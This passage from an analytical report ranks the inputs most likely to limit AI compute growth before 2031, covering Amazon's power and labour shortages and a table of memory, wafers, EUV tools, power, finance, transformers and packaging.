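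Idle chips and full buildings suggest that power is the limit at some Amazon sites. But buyers who fear a chip shortage can also fill warehouses, as buyers who feared metal shortages did in 1942. 龙 relays the view that Amazon was taking racks early to keep competitors from getting them first.

The power shortage may itself come from a shortage of workers. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who leads the building of AI infrastructure at AWS, told employees that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon had to pay to house them for the two or three years a project takes. In 2023 he had told Jassy that AWS would no longer be short of capacity by 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity that year too.

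### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks seven inputs by how likely each is to limit the growth of total AI compute for at least a year before 2031. The order is a judgment, and the dates assume that demand keeps growing quickly.

| Input | Time to expand | Other users | Substitutes | Evidence in late 2026 | Could limit growth in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | 2 to 3 years for a new fab | Phones and PCs, but AI already takes a large share | Slower memory, fewer stacks | Record prices, HBM sold out | 2026–2028 |
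| 2. Advanced logic wafers | 2 to 3 years for a new fab | Phones and PCs | Older processes, with worse chips | TSMC sold out | 2026–2027 |
| 3. EUV tools | About 2 years per order; ASML's new site opens in 2029 | Phone and PC chips | More DUV exposures, costly below 7 nanometers | ASML can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028 | 2028–2030 or later |
| 4. Power at the site | Months for some generators, over 3 years for many grid connections | Almost everyone | Engines, fuel cells, flexible use | Some of Amazon's racks waiting for power | 2026–2030, in some regions |
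| 5. Finance | Weeks, if lenders are willing | Companies' other projects | Leasing, selling shares | Negative free cash flow at three big companies | 2027 onward, if returns disappoint |
| 6. Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | Utilities and factories | Smaller or used units, on-site power | Long waits, few proven delays | 2026–2028, at some sites |
| 7. Packaging | About a year | Few | Intel's EMIB process | Probably no longer the limit | Short periods, as packages grow |

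Memory would limit AI compute first, because AI already uses so much of it that companies can't keep diverting supply from other products for long, and the new fabs will not be in full production before 2028. Advanced wafers are nearly as scarce, but AI companies can still take more of the supply that now goes to phones and computers.

Power ranks fourth even though it has left some chips idle. AI uses a small share of most countries' electricity, and an owner of expensive accelerators can afford generators that other customers would reject. The ranking would change if several large states followed New York in banning new data centers, or if Amazon's stock of stored racks grew from two weeks' worth to several months' worth.

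EUV tools come closest to satisfying all five premises for more than a couple of years. Only ASML makes them, the substitutes are poor, and more money can't increase the supply much before 2029. They rank third only because it is so uncertain when they would become the limit. Under the main example's assumptions, AI compute would still grow by about 60% a year after that point, and faster if ASML expanded more than it now plans to.
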